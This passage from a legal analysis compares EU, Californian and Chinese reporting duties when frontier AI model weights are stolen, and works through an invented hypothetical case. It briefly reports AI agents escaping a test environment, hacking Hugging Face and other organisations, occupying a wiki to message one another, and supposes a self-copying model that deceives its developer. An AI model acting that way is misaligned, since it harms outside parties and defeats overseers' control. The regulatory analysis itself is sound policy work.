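Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious only if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm (quoted in a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). The listed harms are those in the table above, except the cybersecurity breach. A theft may well be an "incident", but until someone uses the stolen model, it has not led to death, injury or a failed power grid.

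Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, makes a broader reading harder to defend. It refers to reporting when the development or use of a model causes a serious incident, then turns to cybersecurity and lists model theft among the dangers providers should protect their models against. The legislators had evidently considered theft and treated it as something to prevent rather than report.

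The theft itself might count as "serious harm to property", since weights are very valuable and their secrecy cannot be restored. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, discusses the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents and lists the significance of the property and the permanence of the damage among the relevant factors. Both favour the argument. Against it, the owner still has an intact copy of the weights and has lost exclusivity. The guidance is also of limited help because it concerns high-risk AI systems, a different class of product, and the European Commission (2025) expressly left the duty of systemic-risk model providers out of the draft. The property argument is reasonable, but a company that preferred not to report the theft could reasonably dispute it.

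The fundamental-rights category could apply if the thief also took users' conversations and the developer had broken data protection law. The developer would then have to report because of the stolen conversations, and might also have to notify other authorities under other EU laws.

Without the Code, the EU's position is fairly close to California's, because a developer has to report a theft only after it has caused harm. The Act's list of harms is wider, since serious property damage counts without a billion-dollar threshold.

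This also causes a problem within the Code. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails for any term defined in Article 3 of the Act, including "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that it must report exfiltration within five days only if the exfiltration has led to one of the harms in that definition. On this reading, the five-day rule would still shorten the deadline for reporting a breach that damaged property from fifteen days to five. But the Code lists a breach as an outcome in its own right, alongside death and injury, and a signatory that has promised to interpret the text by its purpose would struggle to defend a reading that leaves most thefts unreported. The better view is that signatories must report the theft itself, although there is real doubt.

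### Who has signed

Most of the companies with leading closed models have signed the Code. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the list. A missing signature matters less for models whose developers publish the weights anyway, though it still matters before release.

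Companies that don't sign the Code remain subject to the Act and can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They must still report serious incidents without undue delay. But if the narrow reading of Article 3(49) is right, a non-signatory whose weights are stolen has no serious incident to report until the theft causes harm.

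The consequences for a signatory that doesn't report a theft are less clear than the deadlines. The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, but not for every breach of the Code, which is one way of showing compliance with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* calls the signatories' commitments "binding obligations", which is an overstatement if it means that every breach can be fined. The Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A company that hid a theft would lose much of that benefit and would have to explain how else it had met its duties under the Act. It could still argue that the Act never required it to report the theft.

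The theft would also raise the question of whether the company had protected the model adequately, and here the Act does give the Commission a requirement it can enforce. Under the Code's sixth commitment, signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders and outside groups without state backing. The benchmark for such a group is roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A foreign intelligence service could defeat defences built to that standard, and the developer would have to report the theft even though it had met the sixth commitment. That commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, but the reporting commitment has no such exemption.

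### Which models the rules cover

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore in the EU's strictest class but outside SB 53. Many of the 2026 Claude models that fall below California's threshold are probably in this position. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

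A drawback of the low threshold is that rules suited to a dozen large laboratories could burden companies whose stolen models would pose no particular danger. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs say they drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and urge the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test.

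A more important limit is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is released on the EU market, though not testing in real-world conditions, according to MLex (2026). After OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, lawyers disagreed about whether the exemption still applied (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

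The Commission would find it harder to apply the Act to a theft than to an escape. A model that hacks another company has acted on the outside world, whereas a thief who copies an unfinished model takes a file from a laboratory that is still testing it. The Act alone may therefore not apply to an unreleased model, which is probably what a well-informed thief would most want to steal.

The Code extends further because its incident commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. Its references to a "model" also generally include the most advanced versions and those without safeguards. A signatory would therefore find it hard to avoid reporting the theft of an unreleased version of a product already on sale in Europe. The duty to report is less certain for an entirely new model that the company has never offered there, because the Code is a means of meeting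 duties under the Act, and the Act may not yet impose any for such a model.

### Why the drafters treated theft as an incident

The rest of the chapter helps explain the drafters' reasons. A signatory may sell a systemic-risk model only after justifying to the AI Office why its risks are acceptable. The safeguards that Samwald and colleagues give as examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. None of these restrains someone who holds a stolen copy. Copying the weights therefore immediately destroys the basis on which the regulator accepted the model, whatever the thief does next.

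The drafters also justify keeping records before any harm occurs, because information about the causes of an incident is often scattered and companies may lose or overwrite it before they realize that something serious has happened. This reasoning applies with some force to theft. If weights are stolen in March and the theft comes to light only through an attack in September, the server logs from March may be gone. The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The theft of frontier weights is one such risk, since there is no documented case to learn from.

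Critics can fairly object that the five-day rule goes beyond the Act, because legislators listed the harms that make an incident serious and appointed experts added another category. The usual reply is that signing the Code is voluntary, and that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both confirmed it as an adequate way to comply. This answers the complaint that the experts legislated without authority, but it does not make the extra category law.

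A more serious weakness is that the Code is voluntary. Companies sign when the commitment is easy to make, and must keep it when they are most tempted to stay silent. To encourage reporting, the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis credits this with removing some of the incentive to argue that an ambiguous event falls below the threshold, but it will not reassure a company that fears for its share price. The chairs seem to have understood that they could not rely on companies alone, since their statement also called for a dedicated AI Office channel for anonymous whistleblower reports. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which matters because a report on the fifth day does little good if nobody qualified is free to read it.

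### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and risk-reducing measures, and in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as spokesperson Thomas Regnier stressed in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

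The AI Office could use that power to get around the uncertainty about theft by asking every provider of a systemic-risk model whether anyone has taken its weights. A company that concealed a theft in its answer would risk a fine, even if the Act had not required it to report the theft unprompted. However, the AI Office would have to think to ask, and to ask again every few months.

The AI Office has begun to use the power for other purposes. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) linked the inquiry to AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions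 OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report. In November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). An honest answer to the first question might reveal a theft, if the company counts theft as an incident. Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

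No one is publicly known to have reported stolen weights to the AI Office as of early December 2026. The known reports concern models' behaviour. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion and later filed an incident report about a dormant German-language wiki. Its agents had occupied the wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. Hennis doubts that the wiki incident met the Act's definition, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and serious damage to property is hard to see. So a signatory was willing to report an event it could have argued was exempt. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that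 the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

The wiki case also shows the risk of relying on developers to notice incidents. Outside researchers found the agents' posts, which were on a public website, but a stolen file leaves no such trail for outsiders to find. The Commission would not reveal when OpenAI had sent its report, and neither has explained which provision it was filed under. If a developer had reported a theft of weights in the same period, the public might not know.

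## China: theft is graded as a data or network security incident

A developer in China that discovers a theft of its weights must grade the theft to determine whether to report it. The grade depends on the harm to the nation, society or the economy. The developer must report a theft in the top three of the four grades, in most cases within four hours, even if it injured no one. None of the reporting rules in force in early December 2026 mentions model weights, so the developer has to fit the theft into categories that regulators wrote for leaked data and failed networks. The theft of a valuable closed model would probably be reportable because of the owner's losses.

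### How the laws fit together

Three statutes create the duty to report, as Huld explains in *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report incidents that endanger network security. The Data Security Law requires companies to report data security incidents to their industry regulator. The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to notify both the authorities and the people affected when personal information leaks.

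The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, add detail for data that companies handle over networks. They require a company to keep an emergency plan, activate it when an incident occurs and report the incident to the competent authority. None of these texts sets a common severity scale or reporting deadline. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, set both in the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown stresses in *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) that the Measures create no new substantive obligations and only standardise the procedure.

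The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the newest of the statutory texts. Its new Article 20 covers state support for AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The article also promises stronger risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, and JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, both read the article as a statement of policy that places no direct duty on companies. A comprehensive AI law might have covered model weights explicitly, but work on one has stalled, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025).

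### What counts as an incident

Article 12 of the Incident Reporting Measures defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data or business applications in it, and thereby adversely affects the nation, society or the economy. The cause can be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a software defect or almost anything else, so it makes no difference whether a hacker, an employee or the model itself copied the weights.

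Copying weights probably counts as harming data under the grading guide attached to the Measures, even though the original stays intact, because the guide's incidents include leaked and stolen data. They also include altered and forged data, so the guide can cover tampering too. An intrusion in which someone reached the storage but may not have copied anything is harder to classify, because the guide has no category for access alone.

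English versions of the rules differ on whether an incident must affect all three of the nation, society and the economy, or only one of them. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a Chinese law firm's guide, uses "or", while China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, a full translation, uses "and". "Or" fits the grading guide better, because a large enough financial loss makes an incident reportable without any other effect. The draft that the CAC published in December 2023 mentioned only a negative effect on society, according to Protiviti's *《网络安全事件报告管理办法（征求意见稿）》* (2024). By adding the nation and the economy, the CAC made it easier to include a theft that is costly for a company but never noticed by the public.

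### Four grades and their deadlines

The guide calls the four grades particularly major, major, relatively large and general. The Measures do not require companies to report general incidents. The table gives the main thresholds for the other three, as Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) and Huld present them.

| Effect | Particularly major | Major | Relatively large |
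|---|---|---|---|
| Leak or theft of protected data | Core or important data, with a particularly serious threat to national security and social stability | Core or important data, with a serious threat | Important data, with a relatively serious threat |
| Leak of personal information | 100 million people | 10 million people | 1 million people |
| Direct economic loss | 100 million yuan ($14 million) | 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) | 5 million yuan ($700,000) |
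| Critical information infrastructure stops entirely | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Its main functions stop | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Disruption of daily services such as water, power and transport | Over half of a province, or 10 million people | Over half of a city, or 1 million people | Over 30% of a city, or 100,000 people |

Other thresholds cover government and news websites that go offline or spread illegal content after an attack. Each grade also has a catch-all clause for incidents that pose an equivalent threat to national security, social order, economic development or the public interest.

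An AI company, like most companies, would normally have four hours to report an incident to the CAC's office in its province. If the incident involves critical information infrastructure, the operator has one hour to report it to the police and to the authority that protects infrastructure in its sector. Central party and state bodies, and units directly attached to them, have two hours to report to their own cyberspace office.

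A provincial office must in turn report a major or particularly major incident to the national CAC within an hour, so the national CAC should know of such a theft no more than five hours after the company does. For critical infrastructure, the national CAC and the police ministry should know within an hour and a half. The Measures set no such deadline for passing on a relatively large incident.

Huld's table measures the company's reporting deadline from when the incident occurs. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* measures it from when the operator discovers or becomes aware of the incident, and China Law Library's translation of Article 4 supports that reading. That reading is also the only workable one for theft, because under Huld's, a company that took a day to notice the theft would already have broken the law.

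The first report can be brief because four hours is too short for an investigation. It must identify the company and the affected system, and give the time, place, type and grade of the incident, its known effects and the company's response. The company can later add the likely course of events, a preliminary view of the cause, and clues about the attacker, the attack path and the vulnerability exploited. It must also send a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident. The clues about the attack are the most useful to other developers, if the CAC passes them on.

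### Weights as important or core data

The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which includes a file of model weights. It gives special protection to "important data" and stricter protection to "core data", which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's essential livelihoods or major public interests. Regional and sectoral authorities draw up catalogues of important data. None of the reporting rules settles whether a frontier model's weights are important or core data.

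There is a good argument that some weights are important data. Under the national data classification standard, GB/T 43697-2024, data that bear on China's scientific and technological strength or international competitiveness can qualify. The weights of a leading closed model seem to fit, particularly if the model can find ways into Chinese or foreign networks. The argument is much weaker for a model similar to ones whose weights are already public, because its theft would matter little. Core data is a narrower class, and a company would struggle to justify that label for a commercial chatbot.

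Classification as important or core data may not be enough to make the theft reportable. Mayer Brown reads the guide as automatically raising any theft of important data to at least the third grade, and any theft of core data to at least the second. In Morgan Lewis' translation of the guide, the theft must also threaten national security and social stability to reach either grade. The translation is closer to what the guide requires, and a comparison with the rules for banks and insurers supports it, since regulators evidently chose to leave the condition out of those rules. Under gov.cn's *数据安全事件分级*, a grading annex for those two industries, any leak or illegal acquisition of core data is particularly major, with no further test.

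The two readings may rarely produce different results in practice. An authority classifies data as important largely because a leak could endanger national security or the public, so a company whose important data has been stolen would struggle to argue that the theft threatens neither. But the condition still leaves room to dispute how serious the threat is, and the company makes the first assessment, within hours.

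### Direct economic loss

A theft that causes a direct economic loss of 5 million yuan is reportable whatever class of data the weights belong to. This threshold is low compared with the cost of developing a leading closed model, but the grading guide does not define "direct". The owner still has the model but has lost exclusivity, and an accountant could reasonably call the resulting fall in sales indirect.

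Suppose first that only the company's expenses count. It pays 3 million yuan to outside investigators and 2.5 million to rebuild the servers the thief got into. The total of 5.5 million yuan makes the theft a relatively large incident, which the company has to report. If the investigation and repairs cost only 3 million yuan in total, the theft is a general incident on this measure.

If the lost value of the model also counts, a 15% fall in the value of a model that cost 700 million yuan (about $100 million) to develop is a loss of 105 million yuan. That puts the theft in the highest grade, "particularly major". The same theft could be graded "general" if the company counts only its expenses, which gives a company that wants to avoid attention a reason to leave out the lost value.

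Even so, the expenses of investigating and securing the systems that hold a company's most valuable product may well exceed 5 million yuan on their own. The company cannot easily know this within four hours. Under the Measures, the first report should include the incident's grade, so a cautious company would estimate the cost and report, then correct the figure later.

A private loss of this size probably counts as an adverse effect on "the economy", which Article 12 requires. The CAC set the threshold at 5 million yuan, a trivial sum for the Chinese economy, so it is unlikely to have meant to exclude losses that fall on one company.

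### Personal information

Personal information can enter this calculation in two ways. The thief may take user records along with the weights, or the weights may contain personal information, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them.

A theft is easier to grade if it includes user records. If a thief copies the weights and the account details of 1.2 million people, the accounts alone make the incident "relatively large". The company can reach that grade by counting accounts, without deciding how to classify the weights. It must also notify the people affected if the leak may harm them. The public could therefore learn of the intrusion, although the notice need not mention the stolen model.

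Memorised personal information is a much weaker basis for a report. The weights contain no list of names to count, and a developer usually cannot say how many people's details a determined user could extract. If a model was trained on the personal information of millions of people, a regulator could treat the theft of its weights as a leak of all that information, but probably won't, because the same reasoning would make every open-weight release a leak on the same scale.

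### When a theft falls below the reportable grades

Direct economic loss is the firmest ground for reporting a theft of weights alone. The threshold is a specific, low amount, and it applies regardless of how the weights were classified beforehand. User records are a more certain ground, but only if the thief took them too. The catch-all clause could also apply to a model with dangerous abilities, because the company would only have to conclude that the theft poses a relatively serious threat to national security. A company that doesn't want to report could easily avoid that conclusion.

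A theft is a general incident if the direct loss is below 5 million yuan, the leak affects fewer than a million people's information, and there is no serious threat to the country or the public. The theft of a small closed model, or of one its developer was about to publish, could easily meet these conditions.

A developer might have to report the theft to the police even if the incident falls below the reportable grades. Article 4 of the Measures also requires operators to report suspected crimes promptly to the public security authorities, and breaking into a developer's servers to copy its main product would normally be a suspected crime. This requirement does not repeat the grading condition, and Zhong Lun presents it as an additional duty, though a company might argue that it applies only to incidents at the reportable grades because it comes at the end of the article on those grades.

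### The industry ministry's data plan

AI developers in China probably also come under a separate reporting system, because the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises data security in the software and telecommunications industries. Its trial emergency plan for data security incidents, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, has been in force since 1 November 2024. The plan has the same four grades but fits the theft of weights better.

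The plan defines a data security incident as the alteration, destruction, leak, illegal acquisition or illegal use of data that harms national security, the public interest, or the lawful rights of a person or organisation. A theft that harms only the developer's own rights therefore counts as an incident. The reporting form has a box for research and development data and a space for the amount of data in gigabytes.

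The grades still limit what the developer must report. An incident reaches the relatively large grade at a direct loss of 50 million yuan, ten times the figure in the CAC's guide, and the higher grades begin at 100 million and 1 billion yuan. In the example above, the 5.5 million yuan in expenses would be reportable to the CAC's provincial office but not to the ministry's local counterpart. The loss of 105 million yuan would be particularly major for the CAC but only major for the ministry. Under the plan, the theft of ordinary data that no authority has classified as important can still be a relatively large incident if it threatens national security or the public seriously enough. The plan also has a catch-all clause for potential harm.

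A company must report immediately once it judges that a relatively large or worse incident has happened or is likely. If a developer saw an intruder moving towards the servers holding its weights and expected a loss on that scale, it would have to report before the intruder had copied anything. Neither California nor the EU requires companies to report theft that early.

Under the plan, a local regulator that thinks an incident is major or worse must telephone the ministry's data security office within ten minutes and write to it within thirty. The regulators can publish warnings in four colours, from blue to red, that describe the danger and the precautions companies should take. The ministry and local regulators appoint specialist teams to help trace attacks. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, which matters to a developer that has to explain how someone defeated its security.

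### Two guidance documents on AI

The standards committee TC260, which drafts many of China's technical rules on cybersecurity, issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Severity depends on the importance of the service and its data, the business loss and the social harm. In their accounts of the guide, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) and AI Safety in China mention model tampering but not model theft. Stolen weights could reasonably count as a data leak, and the business loss would then help determine its severity.

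Any requirement to report a theft has to come from the laws behind the guide, although AI Safety in China describes the guide itself as "requiring companies to notify regulators of significant incidents". The guide belongs to TC260's series of practice guides, which is meant to publicise standards and offer guidance, according to the preface of a later draft in the series, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). A regulator might still ask a company why it had ignored the guide when preparing for a theft.

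The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with theft more directly. Its first version, from September 2024, warned that attackers could steal or alter a model's parameters, which include its weights. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that Version 2.0, published a year later, builds on that text. But the framework treats theft as a risk for developers to manage and sets no duty to report it, and Zhang and colleagues classify it as non-binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, released the framework, and that both work under the CAC. The regulator that receives incident reports has therefore had advice on weight theft from its own experts for two years, and could add weight theft to the grading guide.

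### Why regulators grade by national and economic effect

Yan Hanbing, CNCERT's deputy chief engineer, defended the Measures when they came out by pointing to increasingly sophisticated attacks. He said skilled hacking groups had repeatedly targeted important Chinese institutions and frequent data breaches had done significant harm. Zhong Lun, in describing the background, calls cybersecurity a field of strategic competition between states. From that point of view, a report is mainly meant to let the government respond to a national problem, and the company's loss matters mostly as a measure of the problem's size.

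Grading also makes the short deadlines workable. The Measures apply to every company that runs a network, from power utilities to online shops, and the definition of an incident is so broad that almost any fault could count. If every company had to report every fault within four hours, the provincial offices would have little time for the serious ones. China's grades exclude trivial incidents but don't require an injury before an incident must be reported, which makes them a more sensible filter than California's.

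The most serious objection is that the grade may depend on a decision made long before the theft. If no authority has listed the weights as important data and the company has not identified them as such, stealing them does not count as a theft of important data, however dangerous the model is. Companies also have a reason to avoid the label, because the ministry's plan requires those that hold important or core data to assess their risks at least once a year and do more emergency drills.

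Economic loss and the catch-all clauses partly address this problem because they do not depend on any earlier classification. Under the ministry's plan, regulators can also decide the grade themselves after the company reports, which lets them correct one that was too low. Classifying the weights in advance also helps, because a company that has already marked them as important can decide within minutes whether to report, while one that starts the discussion after a break-in may use up its four hours. These measures help little if a company grades the theft as general and tells no one, because the regulator will not see the grade and so cannot correct it.

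The penalties for failing to report are modest unless personal information is involved. Huld reports that under the Data Security Law, a company that fails to report can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000) in serious cases such as a large-scale leak. The higher figure is still below California's maximum of $1 million, but the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, which would worry a large developer far more. Breaches of the personal information law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. The amended Cybersecurity Law also raised the maximum fine for poor protection that leads to grave consequences, to 2 million yuan for ordinary operators and 10 million yuan for critical infrastructure.

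A company that reports promptly can receive a lighter penalty or none if it had reasonable protection in place, followed its emergency plan and reduced the harm. But Huld warns that a report can prompt an investigation into whether the company broke other data rules, and mentions a recent case involving Dior. A developer with poor security would have to weigh possible leniency against the risk of such an investigation.

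### Networks inside China

The Measures apply to network operators that build or run networks in China or provide services through them. An operator can be a network's owner, its manager or a service provider, so a cloud company that hosts a developer's weights may have to report a theft from its own systems. Operators must require their security and maintenance contractors, by contract or other means, to report any incident to them promptly. The Measures encourage anyone else who notices an incident to call a national hotline, 12387, but don't require it.

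China's cybersecurity rules have no computing threshold, and they apply to a laboratory's network whether or not the model on it has been released. In this respect they cover more than the EU's AI Act, which exempts much of the work before a model's release. China's AI-specific rules focus on public services and largely leave research alone, according to AI Safety in China's summary of an article by Chinese legal experts.

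The geographical limit is stricter. Article 2 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, translated in JETRO's *中華人民共和国サイバーセキュリティ法* (2026), covers only networks that people build, operate, maintain or use in China. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* likewise describes the reporting duties as covering onshore infrastructure. A theft from an American developer's servers in the United States is therefore outside the Chinese rules, even if the thief works from Shanghai.

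Article 77 of the amended law makes foreign organisations and individuals liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas the old text covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. If the consequences are grave, the authorities can impose sanctions such as freezing assets. The article could apply to a foreign group that stole weights from a developer in Hangzhou, but it doesn't require anyone outside China to report a theft. A Chinese developer that keeps its weights in a data centre in Singapore might have to report a theft if the thief got in through its network in China. If the whole theft took place in Singapore, the developer could argue that the incident happened on a network the law doesn't cover.

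## The same theft under the three sets of rules

The following case is invented. An American company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and sells a closed-weight model in Europe. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 computing operations and first released it in 2026. It keeps the weights on its own servers in the United States. On day 0 an outside hacker copies them. At 10:00 on day 30 a monitoring system raises an alert, and at 10:00 on day 33 the security team confirms that a copy has left the company. On day 121 a criminal group uses the stolen model to help break into a hospital's computers, and the resulting equipment failure injures a patient. On day 150 investigators tell the company that its model was involved.

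The company must report the theft to the AI Office by day 38, and probably has to report it to Cal OES by day 165. It doesn't have to report anything to the Chinese authorities, but would have had four hours to do so if the weights had been on a network in China and the theft had reached a reportable grade.

### How each deadline runs

The EU's five days run from day 33 if the company became aware of the theft only when it confirmed it. They may instead run from the alert, making the report due on day 35, because Samwald and colleagues also start the period when a company can "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that its model is involved. An alert that two terabytes had left the weights server for an unknown address would probably justify that suspicion, but an unusual login probably would not. The company may leave gaps in its first report, so it loses little by filing on day 35. The Code's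 deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", but a theft could hardly count as exceptional when the deadline exists for thefts.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office considers that the AI Act's own reporting duty covers exfiltration of a model's parameters, because a theft may affect the provider's duties to mitigate systemic risk and protect the model. The guidelines deal separately with the harms listed in the Act's definition, so a theft need not cause any of them to be reportable. A company could still argue from the wording of the definition alone that it need not report until the theft has caused one of those harms, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a narrower view than the AI Office. But signatories to the Code have agreed to interpret it in accordance with the AI Office's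 guidance. For them, when they must report is less certain than whether they must.

In California, nothing is due on day 33. The fifteen-day reporting period starts on day 150, when the company discovers that the theft has hurt someone, and ends on day 165. If the group still has the model and seems likely to attack another hospital, the company must also warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of that discovery, by day 151.

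A company could dispute even the day 165 report. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a theft is a critical safety incident only if it "results in" death or bodily injury, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk requires only that a model "materially contribute" to harm. The stolen model helped the group, but the group chose the hospital and carried out the attack. The company could argue that the Legislature deliberately set a stricter test for stolen weights. The better reading is that a theft can result in an injury without being its only cause. Otherwise the category would cover very few thefts, since a thief nearly always has to do something with the weights before anyone gets hurt.

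For China, suppose the company had kept the same weights in a data centre in Shanghai and expected to spend $1 million, about 7 million yuan, on investigation and repairs. If such costs count as direct economic loss, they exceed the 5 million yuan threshold, and the company would have to report to the CAC's provincial office by 14:00 on day 33, or by 14:00 on day 30 if the alert made it aware of the theft. In its published answers to journalists, the CAC gives four hours as the maximum but does not address unconfirmed alerts.

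Under China Law Library's translation, the company has another 24 hours to report the cause of the theft and the attacker's route, but Zhong Lun's guide says only that it must report them in a timely manner.

### Where the 127 days come from

The California report is due 127 days after the EU one. California's deadline is ten days longer, which explains only ten of those days. The other 117 are the time between confirming the theft and learning of the injury. If the company confirms the theft on day *c* and learns of the link to an injury on day *k*, the gap is:

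(*k* + 15) − (*c* + 5) = (*k* − *c*) + 10

With *c* = 33 and *k* = 150, the gap is 127 days, or 130 counting from the alert. If the company had learned of the link on the day of the injury, the gap would be 98 days. If it had noticed the theft only because of the hospital attack, and so learned everything on day 150, the EU report would be due on day 155 and the gap would be ten days. If nobody ever connected the attack with the stolen model, no report would be due in California.

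A shorter deadline in California would therefore make little difference. If the state cut it from fifteen days to five, the report would arrive on day 155, still 34 days after the injury. The AI Office would have received its report 83 days before the attack, and a Chinese provincial office 88 days before it.

If the patient's injury is serious, the company must also report it to the AI Office by day 165, the same day its report to California is due. Without the separate category for cybersecurity breaches, the EU deadline would be no earlier than California's in this case. If the patient had died, the EU report would be due on day 160, and the California report would still be due on day 165.

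The AI Office may have closed its file on the theft by then. Suppose the company repairs its defences, reassesses the risks and treats the incident as resolved on day 80. It sends one update by day 66 and its final report by day 140, ten days before it learns about the hospital. The report on the injury would then reopen the case. The Commission's template, as act legal points out, has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, so the company would be wise to mention the earlier theft in the text.

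### Changing one fact at a time

In the table, "clear" means the text of the rules settles the answer (for EU signatories, the text together with the guidance they have agreed to follow). "Open" means a company could reasonably argue for a different answer. Each row changes only one fact of the case. The last column also assumes that the weights were on a network in China and that the response cost 7 million yuan. Without such a network, the answer for China is a clear "none". EU dates count from confirmation on day 33.

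| What changes | EU: AI Office | California before the injury: Cal OES | California after the injury: Cal OES | China: provincial CAC office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 38. Clear | None. Clear | Day 165. Open | Day 33, within 4 hours. Open |
| An insider takes an unreleased model | Day 38. Open | None. Clear | Day 165. Open | Day 33, within 4 hours. Open |
| The model copies itself | Day 38. Clear | Day 48, if it deceived the developer. Open | Day 165. Open | Day 33, within 4 hours. Open |
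| Access is proved but copying is not | Day 38. Clear | None. Clear | Day 165, if the injury can be linked to the access. Open | Day 33, within 4 hours. Open |
| The developer has not signed the Code | Without undue delay, no fixed day. Open | None. Clear | Day 165. Open | Day 33, within 4 hours. Open |
| Training used 5 × 10^25 operations | Day 38. Clear | None. Clear | None. Clear | Day 33, within 4 hours. Open |
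| The victim is a Chinese company | Without undue delay, if it sells the model in the EU. Open | None. Clear | Day 165, if SB 53 applies to it. Open | Day 33, within 4 hours. Open |
| The harm is a $40 million loss and no injury | Day 38. Clear | None. Clear | None. Clear | Day 33, within 4 hours, then an update on day 150. Open |

The answers for China are all open because the grading guide does not define direct economic loss. In most rows, a company that wanted to avoid reporting would dispute the costs rather than the facts of the theft.

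### An insider, a self-copying model and missing logs

If an engineer steals an unreleased model, whether the company must report the theft in the EU depends mainly on how it made the model. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities, as the same model. If the unreleased version comes from the same run as a product on sale in Europe, it is therefore part of a model already on the market, and the company must report its theft by day 38.

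A model from an entirely new training run is a harder case, because on day 33 the Act's exemption for research and development before release may still apply to it.

Several arguments support the opposite view. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and a developer may have to notify the Commission of a powerful model before training has finished. Recital 115 also refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. If the company released the model in Europe on day 60, its silence after that date would be hard to defend, because the Commission would regard the stolen file and the released product as one model. If the company never offered the model in Europe, it could reasonably argue that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

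Neither the engineer's job nor the lack of a release changes the result in California or China.

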